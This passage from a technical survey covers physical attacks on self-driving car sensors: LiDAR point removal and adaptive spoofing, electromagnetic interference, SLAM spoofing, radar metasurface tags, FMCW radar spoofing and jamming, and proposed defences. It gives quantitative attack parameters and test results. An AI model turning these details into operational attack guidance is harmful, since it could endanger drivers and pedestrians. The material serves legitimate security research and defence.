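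The team simulated a car driven by Apollo approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h. If the removal attack began at 18 metres or more, the car crashed in every run with the VLP-16, VLP-32c and Helios. If it began at 10 metres, only one run in 30 ended in a crash, presumably because the car was already braking. None of the 70 attacked runs with the XT32 ended in a crash. Outdoors, the attack hid five parked cars from Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

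The success of injection attacks depended strongly on the detector's training data. Sato and colleagues simulated a phantom car with the timing errors they had measured. The PointPillars detector reported the phantom in 10% of cases on average when trained on Apollo's data, 16% when trained on Waymo's, and 100% when trained on nuScenes. The nuScenes version could detect a car from as few as 10 scattered points. This sensitivity helps it detect real cars that are mostly hidden, and also made it harder to fool with removal attacks. The test favoured the attacker because it counted any overlap between the detected box and the intended position as a success.

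Fingerprinting, by contrast, protected real objects well but still let about 100 false points through on the XT32. Detectors found a phantom car in 100 points nearly as often as in the full shape, so a sensor with fingerprinting alone may still report phantoms.

### An attack on fingerprinted sensors

The high-frequency attack fails against a fingerprint because the false pulses are too far apart. If the sensor tolerates a timing error *T<sub>α</sub>* and false pulses arrive at an interval *T<sub>A</sub>*, the chance that one falls in the right place is roughly

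$$p = \min\!\left(1, \frac{T_\alpha}{T_A}\right)$$

Faster firing should raise this chance, but it also overheats the attacker's laser. The pulses then weaken until they no longer overpower the real echo.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues avoided overheating the laser by firing rapidly only while the sensor scans the object to be hidden, so the laser cools during the rest of the scan. This adaptive attack requires partial ("gray-box") knowledge of the sensor's scan timing, but the attacker does not have to predict individual shots.

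Indoors, with the equipment 2 metres from the sensor, the adaptive attack removed all points in a target area 20 degrees wide on the Hesai AT128 and 96% on the XT32. The ordinary high-frequency attack never removed more than about 20% on either. Wider areas left less time for cooling, and at 60 degrees the share removed fell to 90% on the AT128 and 38% on the XT32. Outdoors, the attack made the detector miss a parked car 12 metres from the XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

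Fingerprints also differ in quality. The Livox Mid-360 has one, yet the ordinary attack removed every point in its target area, so listing the feature on a data sheet guarantees little. A tighter timing tolerance would help because the attacker would have to fire even faster.

### Road tests at 60 km/h

Nearly all earlier experiments used sensors that were stationary or moving at 5 km/h or less. The difficulty at higher speeds is keeping the beam on a sensor smaller than a football. At a distance of 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree moves the beam by 1.7 metres.

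Sato and colleagues tested an automatically aimed laser on a private road. They placed the equipment at the roadside and a pedestrian 10 metres in front of it, 2 metres to the side of the lane. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards them at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the equipment, and they measured its effect over the last 70 metres before the pedestrian.

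The table compares the share of scans at 60 km/h in which the detector missed the pedestrian, with and without the attack. The figure for the attack is its reported success rate, which is assumed to equal the rate of missed detections.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, high-frequency attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
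| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

On the Horizon, which has timing randomisation but no fingerprint, the attack made the detector miss the pedestrian in at least 96% of scans until the car was 20 metres away. The paper uses 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time, so a car at that speed that first detected a pedestrian in its path at 20 metres would hit them. Higher speed did not make the attack less effective.

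The result on the fingerprinted AT128 is harder to interpret. Beyond 50 metres, the attack cut detection of the pedestrian from 100% to zero. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian 50% of the time both with and without the attack, so that figure shows no effect of the attack. The team used a different detector with this sensor, which may explain the poor detection without an attack. At 60 km/h, a car travels from 30 to 20 metres away in 0.6 seconds, or about six scans at ten scans a second. If the detector finds the pedestrian in half of those scans, the software might start braking in time, depending on how many detections it needs. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's lower success at short range to their equipment, which sometimes failed to register the LiDAR's pulses, and they expect improvements to fix this.

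The conditions favoured the attacker. The road was straight and flat, and the car had only one LiDAR. The attacker's equipment could only turn from side to side, so the attacker set it to match the LiDAR's known height. For the AT128, the attacker also needed the scan timing. Bends, bumps and other traffic would make aiming harder. Removal has to last for many scans in a row, whereas a phantom that appears for only a few can cause hard braking.

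These runs measured only detection, because a person was driving. To test software in control, the team used a small automated vehicle running an older version of Autoware with a VLP-32c, which has neither timing randomisation nor a fingerprint. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under the removal attack, it drove into the inflatable car at up to 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a phantom wall and stayed there until the attack ended. The team did not attack a commercial robotaxi, whose sensors may have unpublished defences. The team informed companies that use LiDAR in automated vehicles before publication.

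The scattered points are conspicuous, so software could check for them. Sato and colleagues recommend that a car detect a jammed sensor and slow down. This would prevent most of the harm from a removal attack, but would also let an attacker slow or stop traffic at will.

### Interference with the electronics

An attacker can also bypass the optics by directing electromagnetic interference at the LiDAR, as in PhantomLiDAR, which Zizhi Jin and colleagues presented at NDSS in 2025. The LiDAR's wires and circuits act as small antennas, and a strong enough signal induces voltages in them. The electronics process a voltage induced in the receiving circuit as if light had caused it. PhantomLiDAR also targets the beam-steering parts and the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's condition.

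In tests on five commercial LiDARs, electromagnetic interference had effects ranging from disturbed, false or missing points to a sensor that switched off. An optical filter does not block the interference, which enters behind it. The usual remedies are shielding and filtering the electronics. LiDAR makers already test for electromagnetic compatibility, but those tests check for ordinary interference and do not simulate an attacker who searches for the most damaging frequency.

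### False landmarks

False points can also disturb a vehicle's estimate of its own position, as the moving mirror did. SLAMSpoof, a 2025 attack, injected a false wall at a fixed distance while the vehicle's software matched successive scans. It worked mainly in places with few distinctive features. In a street full of corners and posts, the correct matches outweighed the false ones.

The team then made the false wall move towards and away from the vehicle. In simulated attacks at 100 places along each of three campus routes, the moving wall caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026, *D-SLAMSpoof*). The wall has to move slowly enough for the software to keep accepting the false matches, a limit that also applied to the mirror.

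An indoor physical test with a VLP-16 had a success rate of nearly 100%, but this rate was calculated by running the software 100 times on each recording with different random settings. It shows that the error did not depend on chance in the software, but is weak evidence of how often a new attempt would succeed. Unlike attacks with mirrors, this attack needs a predictable scan pattern, so Nagata and colleagues expect it to be less effective against sensors with timing randomisation or fingerprints.

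ISD-SLAM, a proposed defence, compares the LiDAR's position estimate with readings from motion sensors, which laser light does not affect. If the two disagree on direction or speed, the vehicle relies on the motion sensors until the attack ends, then restarts the LiDAR's position estimate. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct, and it detected 97% of the attacks' effects. Motion sensor errors grow with time, so the method works better for a vehicle that passes an attacker within seconds than for one that stops beside them.

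### Recovering the real echo

Jamming hides the real echo without destroying it. The echo still reaches the detector and appears in the full waveform, the complete record of light received over the listening window. The sensor then picks one peak and discards the rest. PULSAR-Net, a neural network that Yoshida and colleagues developed, works on the waveform before the sensor picks a peak.

Many newer LiDARs fire several lasers at once and detect the echoes with several receivers. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so the same false pulses appear in every receiver at the same instant. Real echoes usually differ from beam to beam because the objects are at different distances. One defence uses this difference to detect spoofing. A neural network labels each part of the waveform as background, real echo or attack, deletes the attack pulses, and takes the highest remaining peak as the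 distance.

A simpler method subtracts the signal common to the receivers. Yoshida and colleagues tried this and recovered at most 46% of the points in simulated attacks. Subtraction also weakens real echoes, because neighbouring beams that hit the back of the same lorry return at nearly the same moment. PULSAR-Net placed at least 82% of points within half a metre of their true distance when it used four or more receivers together. With a single receiver the figure was 68% to 73%, and without any defence it was about 3%.

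The team trained the network only on simulated attacks, then tested it on a LiDAR built with a manufacturer to output its waveforms. The recordings covered 700 scans with 3,106 labelled vehicles, 3.4 to 59 metres away. Of the vehicles that jamming had erased, the defence recovered 92% when the LiDAR was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. The team had no attack-free recordings of the driving scenes, so some of the missing 27% may be vehicles the detector would have missed anyway.

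PULSAR-Net processed about 32 scans a second, but on a top-end desktop graphics card. It also needs data that most LiDARs throw away, so the manufacturer has to build it in. Its real-world tests used the ordinary high-frequency attack, not the adaptive one. If the attacker's light saturates the detector, the real echo may leave no trace in the waveform to recover.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a receiver chip that rejects false pulses before the sensor computes a distance. It extends the existing kind of fingerprint by having the sensor choose, for each shot, both a random gap between two pulses and a random ratio between their strengths. The receiver accepts a pair of pulses only if both the gap and the ratio match the chosen values within a small tolerance. Distance and reflectance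 weaken both pulses equally, so the ratio does not change. A rapid stream of equally strong false pulses can match the gap by chance, but it will usually have the wrong ratio.

In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the high-frequency attack ruined every measurement without the new check, and 73% survived with it. The result is early because Nonaka and colleagues applied the strength check to recorded data afterwards, rather than on the chip during the test. They had scanned the scene twice under attack, with the laser at two different strengths. The test took place indoors and did not include the adaptive attack. The design does not protect against an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses.

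The method also has physical drawbacks. With a ratio of 5 to 3, the weaker pulse has 60% of the stronger one's power, so a sensor that can barely detect the stronger pulse at 200 metres would lose the weaker one beyond about 155 metres. Very strong echoes, such as those from road signs, can saturate the receiver and make the measured ratio wrong. A sensor would need an exception for such echoes, which an attacker might try to imitate.

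Kentaro Yoshioka's group at Keio University worked on both defences, as well as on the two NDSS spoofing studies and D-SLAMSpoof. The defences were therefore tested against realistic attacks, but other laboratories have yet to confirm the numbers.

### Coherent LiDAR

Every LiDAR in these experiments measures distance by timing pulses. Coherent LiDAR works like the FMCW radars described earlier, except that it sweeps the frequency of a laser. Its receiver can register the beat produced by another laser's light only if the two lasers have almost exactly the same frequency. At 1,550 nm, a wavelength difference of 0.01 nm corresponds to about 1.2 GHz, which is too high for a receiver that handles beats of a few hundred megahertz. Coherent LiDAR would therefore mostly filter out the stray pulses that jam an ordinary LiDAR.

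Coherent LiDAR is not fully protected against spoofing and jamming. It would still treat its own light reflected from a mirror as a valid return, and it could do the same with its own light sent back by a relay. Very strong light of any frequency might also saturate the detector.

Nonaka and colleagues consider FMCW LiDAR somewhat inherently robust, but they base this on its operating principle, not on a spoofing test. Sato and colleagues tested nine sensors, none of them FMCW, and warned that FMCW sensors might respond differently to spoofing. Coherent LiDAR such as FMCW also remains expensive for ordinary cars.

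## Engineered reflectors, spoofing and jamming against radar

Ink barely changes a radar echo because it is thin and hardly conducts. A metal pattern or an absorbing layer of the same size can change the echo greatly. An attacker with a transmitter can also send the radar a false echo.

### Tags that transmit nothing

A thin tag on an object can alter its radar echo by absorbing the wave, sending it elsewhere or changing its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. Absorption is the simplest of these, but the fourth-power law makes it a weak way to hide something large. If a radar can detect a car at up to 200 metres and an absorber removes 99% of the echo, the detection distance falls to 200 × 0.01<sup>1/4</sup>, or 63 metres. The same loss would cut a LiDAR's range from 200 metres to 20. To keep the car hidden from the radar until it is 20 metres away, the absorber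 would have to remove 99.99% of the echo. It would also have to cover every part of the car that reflects strongly. Even if those parts supply 90% of the echo and the absorber removes all of it, the radar can still detect the car at 112 metres.

A tag can instead redirect the wave. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments*, give the rule for a flat surface that shifts the phase of the reflected wave by a different amount at each position *x*:

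$$\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial x} = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\,(\sin\theta_{\text{out}} - \sin\theta_{\text{in}})$$

A radar wave hits a surface at the angle *θ*<sub>in</sub> and leaves at *θ*<sub>out</sub>. If the surface shifts the wave's phase by the same amount everywhere, the two angles are equal, as in a mirror. To send a head-on 77 GHz wave away at 30 degrees, the phase shift must change by a full cycle (360 degrees) every 7.8 millimetres along the surface. Ink shifts the phase by only about 3 degrees. Small metal shapes on a thin sheet can produce any shift up to a full cycle, because they resonate with the wave. Engineers call such a sheet a metasurface, or a metamaterial tag if it is small.

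A tag that rotates the polarisation of a radar signal weakens the echo the radar detects, because the radar's antennas receive mainly the polarisation they send. If the tag rotates the field by an angle *ψ*, the antennas receive cos² *ψ* of the reflected power. A 45-degree rotation halves the received power but reduces the detection range by only 16%, so the rotation must be close to 90 degrees to hide much.

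*MetaWave*, a paper from the 2023 NDSS conference, describes attacks on radar that use tags made of inexpensive commercial materials. Its "vanish" tags hide an object and its "ghost" tags create a false one. In physical tests across 20 environments, the tags at best produced the intended false reading in 97% of cases for distance, 96% for angle and 91% for speed.

The distance result is the most surprising, because a thin tag can hardly delay a wave. Each cycle of delay adds 1.95 millimetres to the measured distance, so a one-metre error would take about 500 cycles, far more delay than a thin sheet can produce. A tag that shifts a reading by metres must therefore work indirectly. It can suppress the nearest echo so that the strongest remaining one comes from something farther away, or it can redirect the wave off another surface, as a mirror does to a LiDAR beam.

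These tags are the closest radar equivalent of a printed adversarial pattern, since both are thin, flat and cheap. But a tag that removes an object's echo does not need to exploit a neural network, because no software can detect the object from an echo that never reached the radar. TileMask, also from 2023, is closer to a printed pattern in that it targets a neural network. It fixes small metal-covered objects to a vehicle so that a network that detects objects in radar data misses the vehicle.

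A tag that reflects the wave away from one radar may send it towards another, and many cars have radars at their corners as well as at the front. *mmVanish*, however, extends the vanish attack to several radars at once. A tag's effect also depends on its angle to the car, which changes as the car approaches. A resonant tag works only over a limited span of frequencies, so a radar that sweeps several gigahertz may still get a usable echo from part of its sweep.

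### Metasurfaces in 2025 and 2026

Most recent metasurface work on car radar aims to make objects easier to detect. *Optically Transparent Meta-Grating Embedded in Rear Windshields for Automotive Radar Detection* (2026) adds arrays of fine wires to a car's rear window. A sloping window normally reflects most of the radar's wave up and away, and the wires send more of it back while leaving the glass transparent. Tests with a commercial radar module showed a stronger echo and stable speed readings even at low speeds. Extrapolating from smaller samples, the paper estimates that a full window could reach a radar cross-section of 1,000 square metres and extend reliable detection beyond 500 metres. That cross-section is 100 times the textbook value for a car. Detection range grows with the fourth root of cross-section, so a radar that can just detect an ordinary car at 200 metres would detect this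 one at about 630. *A Metalens-based Bicycle Safety Reflector for Autonomous Vehicle Radars* (2026) applies a similar idea to bicycles.

The same physics would also work for an injection attack. If a transparent film can give a window the radar echo of 100 cars, a film on a roadside poster could probably give the poster a similar echo. The false object would be stationary, and the driving software described earlier often ignores stationary radar returns at motorway speed, so it would matter more in town. Its strong echo could also hide a real object beside it by raising the radar's detection threshold for neighbouring distances.

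Programmable metasurfaces, which change their reflection electronically, have led to more elaborate attacks, but not yet on cars. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, reproduced the radio reflections of recorded events, such as a person walking, in front of indoor sensors. When the attacker had only an eavesdropping antenna, a classifier trained on genuine recordings assigned 58% of the fakes to the intended activity, against 20% by chance. Their model assumes that the surroundings stay still during the attack and that the surface switches at least as fast as the sensor takes measurements. Both conditions would be much harder to meet with a car radar, which moves and may send a new sweep every 33 microseconds.

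Other recent papers are less related to driving. In *MetaHeart*, Zivanovic, Liao and colleagues (2025) used a changing metasurface to fake heartbeat readings. *The Battle of Metasurfaces* (2025) covers security where such surfaces steer wireless signals, and *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) covers close-range imaging.

Chen and colleagues note that a passive malicious surface emits no signal of its own, so a search for an unauthorised transmitter will not find it. The victim has to distinguish it from ordinary blockage, movement or a hardware fault. They also write that few incidents outside research have been publicly documented.

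### Faking a distance and a speed

An FMCW radar measures distance from the frequency difference between its outgoing sweep and the echo. If an attacker sends a copy of the sweep that arrives a time *τ* after the original began, the radar detects a phantom object at a distance of *cτ*/2. With a sweep slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, a copy that arrives 200 nanoseconds late produces a 6 MHz difference, and the phantom appears 30 metres away.

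The radar computes speed from the change in phase between sweeps, so the attacker also shifts the phase of each copy relative to the one before it. In the earlier example, a shift of 120 degrees per sweep fakes an object approaching at 20 metres per second. The phantom's distance and speed have to agree, because a simple check inside the radar can reject a phantom whose distance falls by 20 metres in a second while its phase indicates no motion.

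Stray signals from other cars rarely meet these conditions. According to Graff and Humphreys, a radar's receiver handles only tens of megahertz at a time, a narrow band that moves quickly through the spectrum. If the receiver handles tones up to 10 MHz and the sweep has a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, the receiver accepts a copy of the sweep only if it arrives in the first 0.33 microseconds after the radar's own sweep starts. Ordean and Garcia describe a typical radar that sends 50 sweeps every 200 milliseconds and is silent for almost 99% of the time. On those figures, a single sweep sent at a random moment would have about one chance in 12,000 of producing a tone the receiver accepts. To look like a steady object, the interference would have to succeed again on the following sweeps.

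A deliberate attacker has to match the radar's timing, and small clock errors make this difficult. If the attacker's clock runs slow by one part in a million, each second of transmission adds a microsecond of delay, and the phantom object appears to recede at 150 metres per second. Komissarov and Wool corrected for this drift in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021). Their attacker drives in front of the victim with a rear-facing radar, listens to the first sweeps of each burst, and sends false versions of the rest with a chosen delay and phase.

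They simulated two situations, 15 times each. In the first, the car in front seemed to brake at 10 metres per second squared, and its measured distance fell from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds. In the second, it seemed to accelerate away while its true distance stayed the same, which could make the victim's cruise control speed up. In both, the intended distance and speed stayed within the measured error.

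The experiment did not reproduce road conditions, however. Two software-defined radios, which generate signals in software, acted as attacker and victim, connected by 15-metre cables. They worked at 1 GHz, where a given clock error shifts the phase 77 times more slowly than at 77 GHz. The sweep covered only 28 MHz, so the distance resolution was 5.4 metres, compared with 15 centimetres for a 1 GHz sweep. The experiment shows that one transmitter can fake both quantities consistently, but not whether this works through the air at a car radar's frequency.

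### Attacks through the air

Ordean and Garcia wirelessly attacked a 77 GHz radar with an identical unit facing it from 4 metres away in a laboratory. Both were reference units that the car industry uses to calibrate and test driver-assistance systems. The attacker knew the main features of the victim's sweep but did not synchronise with it, so the two sweeps drifted relative to each other. The attack created phantom objects that moved because of this drift, at a speed the attacker could adjust. With two antennas, it also produced two phantoms at the same distance in different directions.

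The paper gives the phantoms' speed as 0.016 metres per second and also as about 0.5 km/h, but 0.016 metres per second is only 0.06 km/h. At either speed, a phantom would barely move relative to the victim, so to a moving car it would resemble a vehicle ahead travelling at nearly the same speed.

The attack also hid real objects by raising the noise in the victim's receiver. A radar's detection threshold rises with the power at neighbouring distances, and the added noise raised it enough to hide every real object when the radar averaged those power levels. When the radar ranked them instead, it still detected only one real object, a metal corner reflector, which returns an unusually strong echo. The attacker could then add phantoms strong enough to stand out above the noise.

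Two of the victim radar's settings made spoofing easier in the test than it would be on a road. Its sweeps rose at about 2 MHz per microsecond, compared with tens of megahertz per microsecond for typical car radars, so the receiver would accept a false copy over a much wider range of arrival times. The stated false-alarm probability was 0.39, whereas the earlier example allowed one false alarm in a million. If the two probabilities are defined the same way, a phantom could pass the detection threshold with very little power.

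Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, tested a radar on a Lincoln MKZ with Baidu's Apollo driving software. They drove the car past their roadside transmitters in a car park at about 10 mph and fed the radar's detections into Apollo to see what it would decide. With a phantom obstacle 13 metres ahead, Apollo kept the car waiting after the traffic light turned green. If the phantom was more than 15 metres away and there was a second lane, Apollo drove round it. In other runs, a phantom caused a lane change or an emergency braking decision.

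The braking scenario assumed a car at 50 km/h and a phantom 27 metres ahead. According to the paper, the car would cover this distance in 1.94 seconds, less than the average driver's reaction time of 2.3 seconds. But an automated car brakes sooner, and it would stop for an object that isn't there. A human driver following closely behind would be in more danger.

### Faking a direction

A phantom from a single transmitter appears in the transmitter's direction, however far away the phantom seems to be. This makes it difficult for an attacker at the roadside to place one in the car's lane. If the transmitter is 26 metres away and 3 metres to the side of the car's path, its angle from the radar is 6.6 degrees. A phantom 20 metres away then appears 2.3 metres to the side, outside a lane 3.7 metres wide. As the car approaches, the angle grows and the phantom moves further out. Komissarov and Wool's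 attacker avoids this by driving in front of the victim.

Sun and colleagues used several transmitters instead. The radar merges signals that share a distance and a speed into one object, which it places somewhere between the transmitters. With two synchronised transmitters at −10 and +7 degrees, the radar reported one object at 4 degrees. The paper's formula predicts the mean of the two angles, −1.5 degrees, so it is only a rough guide. The transmitters' relative power probably explains the gap, because in another test the reported object moved from 3 to 7 degrees when the team increased the power of one transmitter.

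Synchronising transmitters at 60 GHz is very hard, so the team also tried two unsynchronised ones that sent related noise. This also put the phantom at 4 degrees, and the noise helped drown out the real echo. Together, these effects can make a real vehicle appear to be in another lane. In one scenario, the attack made a stationary obstacle 40 metres away appear 6 degrees, or about 4 metres, to the side of its true position, and the car accelerated towards it. The team inferred from Apollo's decisions that the car would crash, and did not stage a crash.

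On the testbed, spoofing was reliable only up to 26 metres and failed when the attacker was more than about 10 degrees from the centre of the radar's beam. A transmitter 3 metres from the car's path passes that angle when the car is 17 metres away, so the attack works over about 9 metres of road, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.6 seconds. Sun and colleagues expect a better antenna to extend the range, which would make the attack last considerably longer. The radar also worked in the 60 GHz band, below the band that most car radars use, and the attackers knew its waveform in advance.

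### Learning the waveform, or reflecting it

A real attacker would not usually know a passing car's waveform. Graff and Humphreys studied whether an attacker could learn it by using an ordinary radar as a receiver. Such a radar picks up only a narrow band at any moment, but it can stay at one frequency and record each time the victim's sweep passes through. The pattern of these crossings gives the timing of the victim's bursts, and repeating this at other frequencies gives the slope and starting point of each sweep. The attacker then refines the estimate until the victim's signal looks like a sharp reflection.

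In simulation, with the radars 50 metres apart and a relative speed of 14 metres per second, the refinement took 12 bursts. Half the signal's power then lay within 0.54 metres in distance and 63 hertz in frequency, equivalent to 0.12 metres per second. The simulation showed that an attacker can learn a waveform, but it stopped before the attacker sent anything, so it did not test whether the phantom would work. It also assumed that the waveform repeats from burst to burst. MadRadar, from Miroslav Pajic's group in 2023, both learned the waveform and carried out an attack, using a software-defined radio to add, remove and move objects in a victim radar's output.

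Another approach avoids copying the waveform. The attacker's device receives the radar's sweep, shifts its frequency by an amount *f<sub>s</sub>* and sends it straight back. The radar adds the shift to the echo's normal beat frequency, so the measured distance becomes

$$d' = d + \frac{c\,f_s}{2S}$$

where *d* is the device's true distance and *S* is the slope. The shift can be negative, so the phantom can appear closer than the attacker. Relaying a LiDAR pulse only adds delay and cannot do this. Prateek Nallabolu and Changzhi Li demonstrated the principle in 2021 with a 5.8 GHz prototype. In 2023 a team that included Dinesh Bharadia presented mmSpoof, which uses a reflect array, a panel of small antennas that sends the radar's signal back with a frequency shift. The frequency shift also changes the phase from one sweep to the next, so a suitable value sets both distance and speed. The team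 tested it against commercial radars in driving scenarios, without synchronisation or prior knowledge of the waveform.

The table compares the four studies that report their test conditions in most detail.

| Study | Victim | Connection | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komissarov and Wool | software radio at 1 GHz | cable | set to read 60 m | consistent false distance and speed |
| Sun and colleagues | 60 GHz radar on a test car | air | up to 26 m | phantoms that changed Apollo's decisions |
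| Ordean and Garcia | 77 GHz reference radar | air | 4 m | slow phantoms, real objects hidden |
| Graff and Humphreys | simulated 76 GHz-band radar | simulated | 50 m | waveform learned, no phantom sent |

### Jamming and the distance law

A jammer has a built-in advantage over a radar. The echo falls with the fourth power of distance, as explained earlier, but the jammer's signal travels only one way and falls with the square. Dividing the two received powers gives

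$$\frac{P_j}{P_r} = \frac{P_a G_a}{P_t G}\cdot\frac{4\pi R^4}{\sigma\,d^2}$$

Here *P<sub>a</sub>* and *G<sub>a</sub>* are the attacker's power and antenna gain, *P<sub>t</sub>* and *G* are the radar's, *R* is the distance to the real object and *d* is the distance to the jammer. If the two transmitters are equally strong and the jammer is on a car with a radar cross-section of 10 square metres, 100 metres away, the jamming signal is about 12,600 times as strong as the car's echo.

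The radar can still detect the car. Its receiver discards any jamming outside its narrow band, so if the jammer spreads noise over 1 GHz and the receiver takes in 10 MHz, only 1% gets through. The radar also adds up many samples of the same echo, which reinforce each other while noise does not. With 256 samples in each of 128 sweeps, this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 33,000. After both steps, the car's echo is roughly 260 times as strong as the noise in its cell, well above the threshold of 22 used earlier. A pedestrian at the same distance, with a tenth of the cross-section, would be barely above it.

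The margin for the car is a factor of 12, so a jammer with 12 times the radar's power would hide it. So would an equally powerful jammer moved to 25 metres from the radar, with the car still at 100, because the jamming becomes 16 times stronger. The echo grows faster than the jamming as distance shrinks, since halving *R* makes the echo 16 times stronger and the jamming only 4 times stronger. The distance at which the echo overcomes the jamming is the burn-through range. A signal that follows the radar's sweep, like the one Ordean and Garcia used, avoids much of the loss in the receiver and needs far less power.

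Chen Yan, Wenyuan Xu and Jianhao Liu presented the first published jamming tests on a car's radar at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2016, along with attacks on other car sensors. Their noise signal made the vehicle ahead of a stationary Tesla Model S vanish from the driver's display. Sun and colleagues regard the radar tests as preliminary because the targeted radar can easily detect simple noise. If it measures an abnormal noise level, it can warn the car that the radar cannot detect objects, which is safer than reporting an empty road.

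### Randomised sweeps

Most proposed defences make the sweep unpredictable. For example, a radar can give each sweep a random starting phase and subtract it again on reception. Real echoes carry that phase, so they line up across sweeps once it is removed. A false copy lacks it, so its contributions from different sweeps partly cancel. With 128 sweeps, its peak is on average 128 times weaker than that of an equally strong real echo. When Sun and colleagues tried this on their 60 GHz testbed, the phantom became a smear with no distinct peak.

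The smeared power still reaches the receiver and raises the noise around real objects, so random phase turns a phantom into weak jamming. Ordean and Garcia do not expect random phase to be particularly effective against their own attack, and Komissarov and Wool warn that it needs extra circuitry and adds phase errors. The phases also have to change from burst to burst. In Graff and Humphreys' simulation, the victim radar repeated the same random phase code in every burst, and the attacker learned the code.

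Changing the starting frequency keeps more of the false signal out. If the radar picks its starting frequency at random within a 500 MHz span and its receiver accepts 10 MHz, a copy sent at a guessed frequency gets in about 2% of the time. In the same 60 GHz tests, the attacker had no meaningful effect on a radar that varied its starting frequency. BlueFMCW, a published frequency-hopping design, had been tested only in simulation when Komissarov and Wool reviewed it. Hopping also leaves less bandwidth for the sweep. If a radar allowed 1 GHz reserves half of it for hopping, its range resolution worsens from 15 to 30 centimetres.

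Randomising the phase or starting frequency doesn't stop a device that returns the radar's own signal, because the reflected sweep already carries the right values. Changing the sweep's slope can expose the device. A frequency shift of 4 MHz places the phantom 20 metres further away when the slope is 30 MHz per microsecond and 30 metres further away when it is 20, while a real object appears at the same distance under both. Nallabolu and Li proposed a waveform that uses this effect by combining different kinds of sweep. To keep the phantom steady, the attacker's device would have to measure each new slope and adjust the shift during that sweep. No kind of randomisation affects passive tags, since they reflect whatever arrives.

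### Checking the signal itself

A radar can also look for signs of a spoofing transmitter. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 3,000 received signals without spoofing, using statistics such as the spread and skew of their strength and phase. It recognised 98.9% of spoofed signals, but the test set contained only spoofed signals, so this figure does not measure false alarms. Their radar produced a burst every 4.2 milliseconds, or nearly 240 a second. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of these bursts, it would raise more than two false alarms a second, so the car would need to wait for several flagged bursts in a row before reacting.

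Received power can also help reveal spoofing. When a car halves its distance to a real object, the echo becomes 16 times stronger, while the signal from a fixed transmitter at constant power becomes only four times stronger. An attacker can correct for this by tracking the car and adjusting the power, which Sun and colleagues' system could in principle do because it already tracked the victim's position. Komissarov and Wool suggest looking for weak sweeps at the start of a burst, while the attacker is still listening. They add that weather can change the signal's strength, and Ordean and Garcia note that a uniform rise in noise would hide the pattern.

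A second radar on the same car makes the attacker's task harder. If two radars 1.5 metres apart both detect an object 20 metres ahead, the directions they measure should differ by 4.3 degrees, but they differ by only 1.7 degrees if the signal comes from a transmitter 50 metres away. The attacker must also match both radars' waveforms. Comparing directions requires radars that measure them to within a degree or so, and works best for a single strong object.

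In 2018 Kapoor, Vora and Kang proposed a different check, in which the radar divides its beam into narrower ones and chooses one at random for each transmission. An echo from a direction the radar did not illuminate must be false. Ordean and Garcia point out that the method existed only in a software simulation of adaptive cruise control. It would also do little against an attacker directly ahead, where the radar has to point its beam most often.

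## Camera attacks on systems that combine cameras with range sensors

Most automated vehicles carry both cameras and range sensors, and their software combines the data into one estimate of the scene, a step called sensor fusion. Experiments since 2021 show that fusion is not a general defence against printed adversarial patterns, because in many fusion networks a wrong image changes how the network interprets correct distances. Researchers have often treated it as one because these patterns leave the LiDAR and radar data correct.

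### Early, mid-level and late fusion

In early fusion, the software joins raw measurements, or simple features computed from them, before most of the processing. In mid-level fusion, a separate neural network processes each sensor's data, and the software merges the resulting features, which are lists of numbers that describe each part of the scene. In late fusion, the software processes the two streams separately until near the end, then combines the results, for example two finished lists of objects. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) use these categories in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* and note that most recent camera-radar models use mid-level fusion.

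Papers use the terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" inconsistently. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) classes the merging of features as early fusion, but one model that Zhou and colleagues call late fusion also merges features. For an attacker, the important difference is whether the software ever produces a complete result from the LiDAR or radar alone. If it does, a printed pattern cannot change that result, and the outcome depends on the rule that combines it with the camera's. If the networks merge features first, the system has no separate result to fall back on.

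According to Cheng and colleagues, the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware use late fusion. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that hand-written fusion rules are easier to debug. Networks that combine intermediate features can be more accurate.

Some systems use the camera and LiDAR in sequence. A camera detector finds a car in the image, and the software then examines only the LiDAR points inside the cone of space that this part of the image covers. If a pattern makes the camera detector miss the car, the software never examines the car's LiDAR points. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, left such systems out of their experiments because any attack that fools the camera detector fools the whole system.

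### How a wrong image overrides correct points

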